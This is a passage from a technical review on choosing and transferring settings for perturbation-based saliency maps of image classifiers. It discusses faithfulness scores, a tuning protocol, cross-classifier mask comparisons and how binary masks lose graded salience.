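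How much the choice of fill matters seems to depend on the method. SEAMS masks lost much of their effect on some images when grey replaced the blur. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* found that the training fill made little difference to Ra-NEM, a network that learns from 10,000 images to rank pixels. The paper subtracted the deletion score, computed with a constant, from the insertion score, computed with blur. On ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, Ra-NEM scored 0.465 after training with noise alone and 0.468 after training with noise, blur and a constant. A network that has to work for thousands of images may have less opportunity to fit one fill than a mask optimised for a single image. The scoring fill still affected Ra-NEM's lead over RISE, which was 0.20 with a constant and 0.06 with blur.

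A more serious problem is that a map can score highly by creating evidence. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) optimised the insertion score directly. They learned five nested masks that keep between 10% and 90% of the image, then averaged them into a map. On ResNet-50, this method reached an insertion score of 0.849, compared with 0.516 for extremal perturbations. But the maps broke into scattered fragments, and their deletion score of 0.207 was the worst in the comparison.

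To interpret the high score, Zhang and McMillan ran the method on an all-black image, targeting each of 999 other classes in turn. The mask could only mix black with one fixed grey, yet ResNet-50 predicted the target class in 97.1% of the trials. They also switched off the internal features whose removal halved the class probability for the intact photograph. The map then kept 82% of its insertion score, while RISE kept 38%. The optimised pixels therefore produced the label largely through features that had not supported the original prediction.

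Choosing among a dozen settings gives the mask much less room to create evidence than optimising every pixel does, but a user who tunes only for insertion could still choose a constraint too weak to prevent it. Scoring with a different fill may not reveal the problem. Zhang and McMillan optimised their masks with a new random colour at every step and scored them with a fixed one, and the artificial maps still came first. They suggest that more realistic fills, such as ROAD's interpolation, might limit the effect, but they didn't test this.

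The two scores can also recommend opposite values of the same setting. Zhang and McMillan built a constrained version of their method that blocks updates pushing the network's internal activations away from their values on the original photograph. They varied its number of steps on VGG16:

| Steps for each mask | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.491 | 0.088 |
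| 100 | 0.512 | 0.117 |
| 200 | 0.516 | 0.125 |
| 300 | 0.518 | 0.129 |

The insertion score is best at 300 steps and the deletion score at 50. The difference between the two is also best at 50, but giving insertion more weight would change that. The scores also have their own settings. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, lists the size of the altered regions, what replaces them, and whether the evaluator tracks the predicted or the true class. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several different measures and reporting where their results differ.

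### What automatic tuning can decide

Several systems tune explanations automatically, but the user or the developer has to choose a measure of quality first. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024), however, says automatic tuning isn't possible for explanations because no single measure captures their quality.

*Why Should I Choose You?* (Cugny, Aligon and colleagues, 2022) introduced AutoXAI, which tunes explanation methods on a weighted sum of scores. In one test, on tables of patient data, the scores measured how stable the explanation is under small changes to the input (weight 1), how well it predicts the model's response (weight 2), and how few features it lists (weight 0.5). AutoXAI ran 25 rounds of Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to decide which settings to try next. For LIME, an explanation with one feature had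 the highest total, 1.023, compared with 1.019 for three features and 0.963 for five.

That order depends on how much weight the user gives to brevity, even though the search is automatic. Recalculating the totals from the published scores with a brevity weight of 0.4 instead of 0.5 puts the three-feature explanation first. A weight of 0 puts the five-feature explanation first.

Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, make the user's choice easier to understand. LIME's kernel width controls how quickly an altered input's weight in the fit falls with its distance from the original. With a narrow kernel, the linear model fits the classifier well near the original input, but it relies on few samples and changes from run to run. A wide kernel gives more stable weights and a worse fit. OptiLIME asks the user for a minimum fit, such as $R^2 = 0.9$ (the linear model explains 90% of the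 variation in the classifier's output), and looks for the widest kernel that achieves it. It does this by maximising

$$l(w) = \begin{cases} R^2(w) & \text{if } R^2(w) \le 0.9 \\ 1.8 - R^2(w) & \text{if } R^2(w) > 0.9 \end{cases}$$

where $w$ is the kernel width. A fit of 0.95 gets a value of 0.85 and a fit of 0.8 gets 0.8, so the search settles where the fit is 0.9. Visani and colleagues tested this on a toy function and a medical table, not on images, and *Green LIME* (2025) describes the choice of width as still under discussion. The principle could carry over to learned masks, though. A user could choose the strongest smoothing at which the mask still lowers the class score by, say, 90% of the drop that a full blur causes.

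For image classifiers, *PnPXAI* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) offers a grid search that by default optimises ABPC, a faithfulness score that needs no annotation. Kim and colleagues tested the search on a ResNet-50 that detects liver tumours in CT slices, and measured the share of each map's total value that fell on the liver. Tuning increased this share for most methods. The gains were especially large for LIME and the related method KernelSHAP, and Kim and colleagues attribute them to the choice of superpixels. This is encouraging because the search did not use the liver annotations, but the check assumes that the classifier relies on the liver and not on something else in the scan.

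### Whether new methods get more tuning than old ones

Cugny and colleagues point out that comparisons of explanation methods usually don't tune each method's settings for the properties a user needs. Tuning can change which method scores best. Ra-NEM's training samples several mask sizes for each image. On ResNet-50, it scored 0.520 with one sample and 0.607 with the six used in the main comparison. RISE scored 0.568, so with one sample Ra-NEM would have scored below RISE. For this network, the comparison reports p < 0.001 for Ra-NEM's leads over the other methods but gives no significance level for its lead over RISE. Five further training runs gave scores between 0.581 and 0.602. The same comparison tested extremal perturbations at only one mask area, 10% of the image, and they scored 0.436. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* acknowledges that this comparison may be biased, because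 a mask of one fixed area isn't designed to rank all the pixels.

In their study of image segmentation, Hasany and colleagues also tried more settings for their own method, MiSuRe, than for RISE. They tried nine combinations of learning rate and size weight, as well as three mask sizes, for MiSuRe, and two thresholds for RISE. The COCO results they used to choose MiSuRe's settings also appear in the main comparison, so they seem to have tuned and tested on the same 181 samples.

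| Method and setting | Agreement with original outline (higher is better) | Area kept, relative to the object |
|---|---|---|
| MiSuRe, learning rate 0.001 | 0.583 | 3.48 |
| MiSuRe, learning rate 0.1 (chosen) | 0.810 | 0.22 |
| RISE, threshold 0.2 | 0.883 | 9.20 |
| RISE, threshold 0.4 | 0.639 | 3.01 |

Both MiSuRe rows use a size weight of 0.01. MiSuRe does better than RISE at a threshold of 0.4 on both measures with the chosen learning rate, but worse on both with the lowest one. MiSuRe's advantage in area is large enough that it would probably remain in a fairer comparison, but how large it would be is uncertain.

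Some studies take more care. Zhang and McMillan recomputed all their maps with the same images, target classes, resolution and fill, but this doesn't ensure that every method is equally well tuned. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) lists the ranges of settings it searched for competing methods on each dataset, including two sets of small greyscale images. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) keeps its own method's settings fixed but changes some defaults of the evaluation library, such as altering patches instead of single pixels. Altering patches suits images better, but these changes also mean that the people proposing the method decided how to score it.

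These examples are too few to show how common uneven tuning is, but they do show that a ranking means little unless readers know how many settings were tried for each method. Similarly, Phang and colleagues found in their own search that a simple but well-tuned method outperformed many that were more complex.

### A protocol for choosing settings

The following procedure is for explaining one particular classifier. It can't establish that a map is correct, but it removes the most common ways of choosing a flattering one.

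1. Write down the question and the criterion before tuning. For example: "Find the smallest mask that removes 90% of the drop in score caused by a full blur, and among masks of similar size prefer the one with the higher insertion score." Localisation belongs here only if the goal is to find objects.

2. Tune on separate images that the classifier wasn't trained on, about 100 if possible. The best of nine equally good settings will look about 1.5 standard deviations better than average by luck alone. If random error shifts a single image's insertion score by 0.04, that is an apparent gain of 0.06. Averaging over 100 images reduces it to 0.006.

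3. Give every method in a comparison the same tuning budget, measured in runs of the classifier. If the best value lies at the end of the range, extend the range.

4. Score some maps that ignore the classifier, such as the whole image, a centred square and random pixels. If one of them does well, change the criterion. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes a deliberately wrong map called Fake-CAM that outperformed leading methods on existing measures.

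5. Test the chosen settings on new images with a different kind of fill. Blur and interpolation make a more demanding pair than grey and black. Then run the method on a plain black image and ask for several unrelated classes. If the classifier starts to predict them, the settings allow the mask to create evidence.

6. Replace the classifier's learned weights with random numbers and make the maps again. They should differ from the originals much more than maps from different seeds do. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, the rank correlation for extremal perturbations was 0.03 on ResNet-50 but 0.28 on ConvNeXt, so the result needs checking for each architecture. A blank map from the randomised network proves little. Its class probabilities are usually close to chance already, which leaves the deletion game almost nothing to lower. Explaining the logit of its top class is a harder test.

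7. Fix the settings, record the software version, and only then look at the cases of interest. If a map turns out to be unusable, report the failure and apply any new settings to all the cases, not just to that one.

8. Publish the range of maps as well as the chosen one. Include every setting whose tuning score is too close to the best to distinguish from random error, and show the two maps that differ most.

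The black-image and random-weight tests detect different errors. A map that simply traces edges could pass the black-image test but fail the random-weight test, while a mask that creates artificial evidence could fail only the black-image test.

### Averaging maps or showing their disagreement

Averaging maps that differ only in their seed cancels random error. Maps made with different settings may measure different things, even when all the settings have passed these tests, so their average can be misleading. Suppose five settings mark a car's wheels, five mark its headlights, and either part alone is enough for the label. The average gives both parts a value of 0.5, although no run showed that the classifier needs both or that each is half as important. The average also depends on which settings the user included. Adding five more that mark the wheels would raise the wheels' value to 0.67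 without any new evidence about the classifier.

A more informative summary gives, for each pixel, the share of maps that rank it in their top 10%. If a dog's face appears in all ten maps and its collar in only five, readers can see which finding depends on the settings. Sorting the maps by setting may reveal why. If the collar appears only with 14 by 14 masks, a coarse mask cell covering the face probably extends onto the collar. A single figure for how much the maps overlap is also useful. Zhang and McMillan compared the top 20% of pixels across three random sequences of fill colours. For their most constrained method, the area shared by two maps was on average 91% of the area they covered together.

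When a use requires a single map, such as a program that has to rank the pixels, it is safer to average only over seeds and small changes around the chosen settings, keeping the fill and objective fixed. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* leaves combining maps across settings to future work, and there seems to be no controlled test of whether people judge a classifier better from an averaged map or from several conflicting ones. Averaging permanently discards the disagreement between maps, so until such a test exists, separate maps are the safer choice for a human reader, who can still average them later.

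## Carrying settings and masks to another classifier or dataset

Tuning settings from scratch for every new network or set of images takes time, so users often reuse what worked before. They may reuse the settings, hoping these also produce a good map for the new classifier, or the mask itself, assuming that a region sufficient for one classifier is sufficient for another. Settings can carry over even when masks don't, since the same blur width and penalty weights may suit two networks that recognise a dog by different parts of its body.

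### Rescaling the settings

The penalty weights depend on the scale of the score. If a score and all the penalty weights are multiplied by the same number, the best mask stays the same. A reasonable first guess for a new classifier is therefore

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda_{\text{old}} \times \frac{D_{\text{new}}}{D_{\text{old}}}$$

where $D$ is the typical drop in the score when the fill replaces the whole image. Suppose the drop is 0.9 for GoogLeNet's softmax probability and 12 for another classifier's logit. Meaningful Perturbation's size weight then rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0013, and its smoothness weight from 0.01 to about 0.13. This is only a starting point, because logits and probabilities don't fall in proportion to each other. Adam can keep its learning rate, since it divides out the scale of the gradient, but plain gradient descent would need a rate about 13 times smaller.

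The classifier's confidence also matters when the score is a probability. At a probability of 0.999, lowering the logit by 0.1 lowers the probability by about 0.0001, and the default penalty for removing one mask cell is also 0.0001. At 0.7, the same change lowers the probability by about 0.02. Two cells with the same effect on the logit can therefore be treated differently if one classifier is much more confident than the other, at least near the start of a run.

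How settings should change for a larger input depends on whether it enlarges the same view or covers a wider one. If a classifier takes the same photographs at 448 pixels instead of 224, every object is twice as wide in pixels, so settings measured in pixels should double. If the larger input covers a wider view at the same scale, objects keep their size in pixels and the mask needs more cells.

| Setting | 224 pixels | Same photograph at 448 | Wider view at 448 |
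|---|---|---|---|
| Blur width | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Mask resolution | 28 × 28 | 28 × 28 | 56 × 56 |
| Upsampling factor | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Mask smoothing | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Jitter | 0 to 3 | 0 to 6 | 0 to 3 |
| Largest starting circle (radius) | 175 | 350 | 350 |
| Size weight, summed over cells | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Leaving the blur at 10 for the enlarged photograph would make it half as wide relative to the image. A pattern that repeated every 40 pixels now repeats every 80, so it would keep 73% of its contrast instead of 29%. The learning rate and the number of iterations can stay the same because mask values still run from 0 to 1.

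Code that applies the penalties to the enlarged mask also needs new weights. If it sums over pixels, enlarging the photograph multiplies the size penalty by four and, with an exponent of 3, halves the smoothness penalty. If it averages over pixels, the size penalty stays the same and the smoothness penalty falls to one eighth of its value.

The same reasoning applies to other methods. In occlusion, a 29-pixel square with a stride of 3 becomes a 58-pixel square with a stride of 6. In the released extremal perturbation code, the cell spacing goes from 7 to 14 pixels, the kernel width from 21 to 42 and the widest blur from 20 to 40, while the target area stays the same. RISE's 7 by 7 grid needs no change because it is defined relative to the image.

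A new dataset can require larger changes than a new classifier. The rules of thumb for blur and mask resolution give a blur width of about 40 and cells of about 20 pixels for a dog's head 60 pixels wide. For a lesion 6 pixels wide in a medical scan, they give a blur width of 4 and cells of 2 pixels, which means a 112 by 112 mask. The two images therefore need different settings, even if the same network classifies them.

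Vision transformers divide the image into patches, which may not line up with the cells of the mask. ViT-S/16 cuts a 224-pixel image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and each patch holds exactly four cells of a 28 by 28 mask. In a transformer with 14-pixel patches, some of the mask's 8-pixel cells cross patch borders, and the two grids line up only every 56 pixels. A 32 by 32 mask would fit, because its cells are 7 pixels wide. The default jitter also moves the image by less than a fifth of a 16-pixel patch, while shifts of 0 to 15 pixels would average over every alignment. It seems that no one has tested whether either change improves the map.

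### What the 2019 pointing game shows

In 2019, Fong and colleagues ran the pointing game on two networks, VGG16 and ResNet-50. They used COCO and PASCAL VOC, a photograph collection with 20 object classes. They report that Meaningful Perturbation, which Fong and Vedaldi had developed on GoogLeNet, was not competitive. The percentages of hits for some of the other methods were:

| Method | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
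|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0 | 88.9 | 51.5 | 56.5 |
| RISE | 86.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 79.9 | 90.7 | 49.7 | 58.5 |
| Plain gradient | 76.3 | 72.3 | 37.7 | 35.0 |
| Centre of the image | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |

This is weak evidence that the 2017 settings failed on new networks, because the paper gives no score for Meaningful Perturbation and does not describe any attempt to retune it. The method had also done poorly on its original network. It scored 37.5% on COCO in 2017, about what the plain gradient scored on VGG16 two years later and far below the 51.5% for extremal perturbations. Ties between pixels at the maximum value could explain the low scores on all three networks.

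The table shows that the best method can depend on the classifier, so a comparison on one network is a poor guide to which method to use on another. On VOC, contrastive excitation backprop gained 10.8 points when ResNet-50 replaced VGG16, while extremal perturbations gained only 0.9. This moved contrastive excitation backprop from well behind extremal perturbations to ahead of them.

### One configuration on several classifiers

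Dabkowski and Gal trained a separate mask-predicting network for each classifier. They used the same loss weights for AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and the localisation errors were 39.8%, 36.9% and 36.7%. AlexNet's masks were slightly larger, which they attribute to a weaker classifier needing more evidence. The fixed weights may also have contributed. The preservation term is the negative logarithm of the class probability, so raising the probability from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.22, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers it by 0.12. Adding evidence to the mask therefore lowers the loss more when the classifier is less confident, and the size penalty doesn't offset this.

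Dabkowski and Gal also kept their training parameters for CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, but gave the mask-predicting network fewer layers. If those parameters included the blur width of 10 pixels, the fill kept little except average colour, as a 70-pixel blur would on an ImageNet photograph. They judged the resulting maps by eye and found them easy to interpret. It is unknown whether a narrower blur would have given better maps.

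Plummer and colleagues used one configuration of Meaningful Perturbation, with 500 iterations and a learning rate of 0.1, for models that compare fashion products and models that compare animals. The method lowered the similarity score of two images instead of a class probability. For fashion, its insertion score was 56.1, close to the 57.1 for occlusion and below the 61.2 for RISE. For animals, it scored 72.4, while the other three methods scored between 76.9 and 77.8. The settings may have suited the animal photographs less well, but this can't be confirmed without results from a second configuration.

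Trędowicz and colleagues provide the broadest test of a fixed configuration. They ran SEAMS, their preservation method, with the same size weight and starting budget on all networks, changing only the input normalisation and image size. On ten ImageNet photographs, with a class probability as the target, the masks came out as follows:

| Network | Share of the image kept | Class probability with blur fill |
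|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 1.7% | 0.93 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.5% | 0.96 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 1.2% | 0.85 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 1.0% | 0.90 |

The configuration finds small masks that preserve most of the score on both kinds of network. The masks for ConvNeXt are smaller and preserve less of the score. ConvNeXt may need fewer pixels, or the size weight may be a little too high for it. SEAMS penalizes small losses of probability only lightly, so a modest change in the weight could explain the difference.

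SEAMS also showed the same strengths and weaknesses on a second large transformer. When Trędowicz and colleagues removed the least salient pixels first and replaced them with a constant, SEAMS had the highest area under the curve on both ViT-B/16 (68.1, against 59.3 for iGOS++) and DeiT-III-B/16 (71.6, against 65.3). When they removed the most salient pixels first and used ROAD's fill, iGOS++ did better than SEAMS on both networks. This consistency is reassuring, but the two networks have nearly the same architecture and differ mainly in how they were trained.

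The same settings can also have a different effect at another input size. Trędowicz and colleagues applied SEAMS to DINOv2 ViT-S/14, a transformer trained without labels, at an input size of 518 pixels. They illustrate the result with a photograph and describe the settings as unchanged. If the blur width stayed at about 20 pixels, it was equivalent to less than 9 pixels on a 224-pixel image. With a 20-pixel blur, a pattern that repeats four times across the picture keeps 8% of its contrast at 224 pixels and 62% at 518. The mask may still look sensible, but it comes from an easier test, because the fill supplies much more of the picture.

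### Retinal images and other medical scans

The dataset furthest from ImageNet in the SEAMS tests is a private collection of 18,690 retinal photographs of 243 newborns. A ConvNeXt-Small network analyses them for retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of preterm infants. With the ImageNet settings, the masks followed the course and width of blood vessels and marked the border between retina with vessels and retina without them. Trędowicz and colleagues note that these features are associated with severe disease.

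Plausible masks show that the settings don't fail outright, but a mask could follow vessels simply because they are the most visible structures in the picture. The deletion test on the same images offers more. It removes pixels from least to most salient, so a higher area is better:

| Method | Area under the curve | Difference from SEAMS |
|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 65.9 | |
| SmoothGrad | 62.8 | −3.1, not significant |
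| Integrated gradients | 61.4 | −4.5 |
| Plain gradient | 58.6 | −7.3 |

SEAMS ranks the pixels at least as well as the gradient-based methods, but its advantage is much smaller than on ImageNet, where it led SmoothGrad by 27.9 points on ViT-B/16. SmoothGrad may work better on ConvNeXt, or retinal evidence may be too spread out for a method that looks for the smallest sufficient region. The settings could also be a poor match for thin vessels. A short sweep of the size weight and blur width on the retinal images would test this last explanation. Adding a random map and another learned-mask method would show how hard the test is.

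Results from another kind of medical image suggest that tuning is worth the effort even when the default settings do not obviously fail. In the liver CT study by Kim and colleagues, the default settings also produced maps, but tuning improved most of them.

### How much masks for two classifiers agree

To find out whether two networks rely on the same pixels, Trędowicz and colleagues compared masks across seeds and across architectures. They measured correlation over all pixels and overlap (shared area divided by combined area) for pixels with a mask value of at least 0.5. For a class probability:

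| Masks compared | Correlation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16, different seeds | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, different seeds | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Trained network and randomised network | 0.28 | 0.04 |

Across all the targets tested, the correlation was 0.83 to 0.87 between seeds and 0.27 to 0.33 between the two architectures. Random error explains little of this difference. Dividing 0.27 by the seed correlation of 0.84, a standard correction for noise in two measurements, raises it only to 0.32. Two masks of equal size share about three-quarters of their pixels at an overlap of 0.62 and less than a quarter at 0.13.

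The masks of two trained networks have a correlation of 0.27, no higher than the 0.28 between a trained network and one with random weights, but their overlap is three times as high (0.13 versus 0.04). The two measures differ because correlation also counts faint values outside the kept regions. If the masks were strictly binary and each covered 1.5% of the image, an overlap of 0.04 would produce a correlation of only about 0.07. Most of the 0.28 must therefore come from faint values, perhaps because the procedure leaves similar traces on the same image whatever the network has learned. An overlap of 0.13 would produce a correlation of about 0.21, so most of the 0.27 comes from pixels that both masks keep. Overlap is therefore more informative for nearly binary masks.

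Two classifiers' masks can also be similar even if the classifiers use different evidence. Dabkowski and Gal describe their masks for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 as very similar, but the networks that predicted those masks shared fixed ResNet-50 layers to process the image. The masks also tended to cover whole objects, and two masks that cover a whole dog overlap even if one classifier uses its face and the other its legs. Comparisons are more informative when the masks have equal and fairly small areas.

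### Scoring one classifier's mask on another

Two masks can mark different pixels and still work for both classifiers. Trędowicz and colleagues tested this on 100 images that ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny both labelled correctly. They kept the 10% of pixels that each map ranked highest, filled in the rest with ROAD's interpolation, and recorded the average class probability:

| Source of the kept pixels | Scored on ViT-S/16 | Scored on ConvNeXt-Tiny |
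|---|---|---|
| SEAMS mask for ViT-S/16 | 58.8% | 53.6% |
| SEAMS mask for ConvNeXt-Tiny | 60.3% | 67.7% |
| Integrated gradients for ViT-S/16 | 28.3% | 28.1% |
| Scattered random pixels | 51.6% | 43.9% |
| Box in the centre | 13.5% | 17.4% |

On ConvNeXt, the network's own mask reaches 67.7%, the mask transferred from ViT-S/16 reaches 53.6%, and random pixels reach 43.9%. The transferred mask therefore keeps about two-fifths of the own mask's advantage over random pixels. The transferred mask's score drops only from 58.8% on ViT-S/16 to 53.6% on ConvNeXt, but this is a less fair comparison because the two networks may respond differently to any damaged image.

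In the other direction, the ConvNeXt mask does slightly better on ViT-S/16 than the network's own mask, though a gap of 1.5 points over 100 images is well within random error. When 20% of the pixels are kept, the transferred masks retain about half of the advantage on ConvNeXt and 85% on ViT-S/16. ConvNeXt's evidence seems to be nearly enough for ViT-S/16, but the reverse is only partly true.

Random pixels are a hard control to beat under ROAD, which fills in missing pixels by interpolating from known ones. Ten per cent of a 224 × 224 image is 5,018 pixels, about as many as in a full 71 × 71 image. When these are scattered evenly, almost every missing pixel has a known one within two or three pixels, while a compact mask leaves large areas with nothing nearby to interpolate from. The SEAMS masks therefore do well to beat random pixels. Beating integrated gradients means little in this test,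 because random pixels also beat integrated gradients.

Another weakness of the test is that most of the 10% comes from pixels that the mask had nearly discarded, since a finished SEAMS mask for a class probability keeps less than 2% of the image. Scoring the mask at its own size, with the blur used to make it, would test more directly whether the region itself transfers.

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, turned this kind of comparison into a general method called cross-testing. They make a map for one network, reveal pixels to a second network in the order of that map, and calculate the insertion score. Since some networks are more confident than others, they rescale each score $s$ to

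$$\bar{s} = \frac{s-b}{t-b}$$

where $t$ is the second network's average confidence on the original images and $b$ its average on fully blurred ones. For example, a network with $t = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$ and one with $t = 0.6$ and $b = 0.05$ might have insertion scores of 0.60 and 0.40. After rescaling, both are about 0.63.

Jiang and colleagues compared 13 networks of similar size on ImageNet images. Traditional convolutional networks, transformers and ConvNeXt formed three groups, and networks responded better to maps from their own group. Distillation, here training a transformer to imitate a convolutional network, moved transformers closer to the convolutional group. It changes the training but not the basic design, so similar architecture alone doesn't guarantee that a mask will transfer.

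### Several sufficient regions in one image

Many images contain more than one small set of patches that preserves 90% of a network's confidence. Before cross-testing, Jiang and colleagues ran a beam search for such sets on all 13 networks, again with a 7 by 7 grid. They then removed patches from these sets one at a time and counted how many of the smaller combinations still preserved at least half of the confidence. The averages per image were:

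| Network | Sufficient sets | Patches in each set | Smaller combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

Identical evidence can therefore produce different masks, so low agreement between two single masks is unsurprising. If two networks had exactly the same ten sufficient sets and each mask showed one of them at random, the masks would match on only one image in ten. Real sets often share patches, which would raise the overlap.

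In photographs with several objects of the same class, such as a basket of strawberries, SEAMS tends to keep one or a few of them because those are enough for the classifier to predict the label. Its high agreement across seeds doesn't show that the chosen region is the only one that would be enough. Every run starts from the same uniform mask, and the seed changes only the random alterations during the run, so all seeds may lead to the same one of several good solutions.

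ConvNeXt and the ordinary transformers lose confidence gradually as patches disappear, while VGG19 and ResNet-50 tend to lose it abruptly (last column of the table). Raising the size weight slightly should shrink the mask slightly on a network that loses confidence gradually, but may have no effect or make the mask collapse on one that loses it abruptly. Penalty weights tuned on GoogLeNet could therefore behave differently on a transformer, even after rescaling.

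A region can be sufficient for a classifier without making sense to a person. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found that CIFAR-10 classifiers stayed confident with 95% of the image masked, when people could see nothing meaningful in the remaining pixels. On ImageNet, pixels near the border were enough for both training and testing. Border pixels must therefore carry statistical information about the class, which any network trained on the dataset could learn. If a mask over the border transfers from one network to another, it may reflect a quirk of the dataset that both have learned. Successful transfer is evidence that the two networks use the same information, but not that this information comes from the object.

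### Masks trained against many classifiers

Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018), in *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction*, train for transfer between classifiers instead of checking for it afterwards. They start from an extreme example in which every image in a dataset consists of two identical copies side by side. One classifier could use only the left copy and another only the right, with equal accuracy, so a correct map for each would mark only the half it uses. A classifier-agnostic map should mark both halves, because some classifier could use either.

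The method trains a mask-predicting network and a classifier in alternation. The classifier learns to recognise images even when the mask hides the evidence it relies on most, so it starts using other evidence, which the mask-predicting network must then learn to hide too. Some versions also keep up to 30 earlier copies of the classifier, so that the mask must work against those as well as the current one.

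Żołna and colleagues tested the classifier-agnostic masks on 20 newly trained ResNet-50s and 17 other convolutional networks. They hid the marked regions and filled the gaps with an inpainting algorithm. The networks recognised these images less often than images processed with masks trained against one fixed classifier, so the classifier-agnostic masks had removed more of the evidence that other networks could use. The test included no transformers, so it doesn't show that the masks transfer between the groups found by cross-testing.

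Localisation error also fell from 53.5% with the fixed classifier to 36.1% with the changing one. Much of that gap seems to come from a weak baseline. When Phang and colleagues trained both kinds of mask with a better objective and tuned the penalties for each, the errors were 39.7% with the fixed classifier and 35.8% with the changing one. Classifier-agnostic training therefore still reduced the error, but by about 4 points instead of 17.

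Penalty weights depend on the classifier being explained. In Phang and colleagues' random search, the best smoothness weight for one deletion objective was 0.01 with a fixed classifier and 0 with a changing one. A single random search can't establish exact values, but a lower weight for a changing classifier is plausible. An adversarial pattern exploits the weaknesses of a particular network and tends to fail when the network changes, so changing the classifier can prevent some of the patterns that the total variation penalty is meant to prevent.

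Classifier-agnostic masks and SEAMS masks serve nearly opposite purposes. Żołna and colleagues set their size penalty so that the masks marked about half of each image, to include everything a classifier might use. SEAMS searches for the least that one classifier needs and keeps a percent or two of the image. The larger mask suits tasks such as finding all the parts of a scan that might matter for a diagnosis. It explains a particular classifier's answer poorly, because it can mark evidence that the classifier does not use.

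### Finding out why two masks disagree

When masks for classifiers A and B differ, there are three likely explanations. The classifiers may need different evidence. They may accept the same evidence, with each mask showing only one of several sufficient regions. Or the settings may be unsuitable for at least one classifier, so that its mask is a poor account of what it uses. The following test can separate them, using the preservation game:

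1. Choose about 100 images that both classifiers label correctly. Make masks of equal area for each, since a larger mask transfers more easily. Rescale every score as in cross-testing, but use each image's own original and blurred scores. Leave out images whose score hardly falls when blurred, because the division becomes unstable.

2. Score each mask on its own classifier with the original fill and with a second one. Then halve and double the blur width and the smoothing. If the score is low, or if the mask changes about as much as it differs from the other classifier's mask, the settings need work before any comparison makes sense.

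3. Score A's mask on B, and B's on A. As a control, use masks from other images, which have a similar size and shape but mark unrelated places. Scattered pixels are a less suitable control because some fills favour them.

4. Run the optimisation for B again, starting from a softened copy of A's mask with values of 0.9 and 0.1 in place of 1 and 0. Compare the final loss with that of B's original run.

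| Own mask on own classifier | A's mask on B | B's run from A's mask | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low or unstable | Any result | Any result | Unsuitable settings |
| High and stable | High | Stays there, with a similar loss | Several sufficient regions |
| High and stable | Near the control | Moves away, to a lower loss | Different evidence |

The fourth step matters when A's mask gets a middling score on B. The classifiers share most of their evidence if the optimiser only has to add a small part to make the mask work, but probably don't if it moves the mask to a different region. The whole test should also run from B to A, because the result can differ. The SEAMS results suggest that ConvNeXt's masks work about as well on ViT-S/16 as its own do, while ViT-S/16's masks often leave out something ConvNeXt relies on. But nobody has published a sweep of SEAMS settings on ConvNeXt,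 so unsuitable settings could still account for part of the difference.

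## Recovering graded salience from a binary mask

A mask can be stable, and sufficient for two different classifiers, without showing which of its pixels matter most. SEAMS, extremal perturbations and MP2 all produce binary or nearly binary masks. The optimisation itself removes the differences in salience between pixels, even for a classifier simple enough to work through by hand.

### Why the best mask is binary

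Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the mask values, $f(m) = \sum_i w_i m_i$, for four pixels with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. With a size weight of $L$, the deletion game minimises

$$\sum_i w_i m_i + L\sum_i (1-m_i) = \sum_i (w_i - L)\,m_i + 4L$$

Each pixel contributes its own term to the loss. The best value of $m_i$ is 0 if $w_i$ is greater than $L$, because lowering $m_i$ then always lowers the loss, and 1 if $w_i$ is less than $L$. With $L = 0.1$, the mask removes three pixels and shows them as equal, although the first matters more than three times as much as the third.

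Repeating the run with other size weights brings the order back:

| Weight of the pixel | $L$ = 0.1 | $L$ = 0.2 | $L$ = 0.4 | Times removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Removed | Removed | Removed | 3 |
| 0.3 | Removed | Removed | Kept | 2 |
| 0.15 | Removed | Kept | Kept | 1 |
| 0.05 | Kept | Kept | Kept | 0 |

The counts give the order of the weights but not the distances between them, which a finer sweep can recover. If $L$ increases from 0 to 1 in small, even steps, the share of runs that remove a pixel equals its weight. If each $L$ is a fixed multiple of the previous one, the counts follow the logarithm of the weight. Pixels whose weights fall between the same two neighboring values of $L$ still get the same count.

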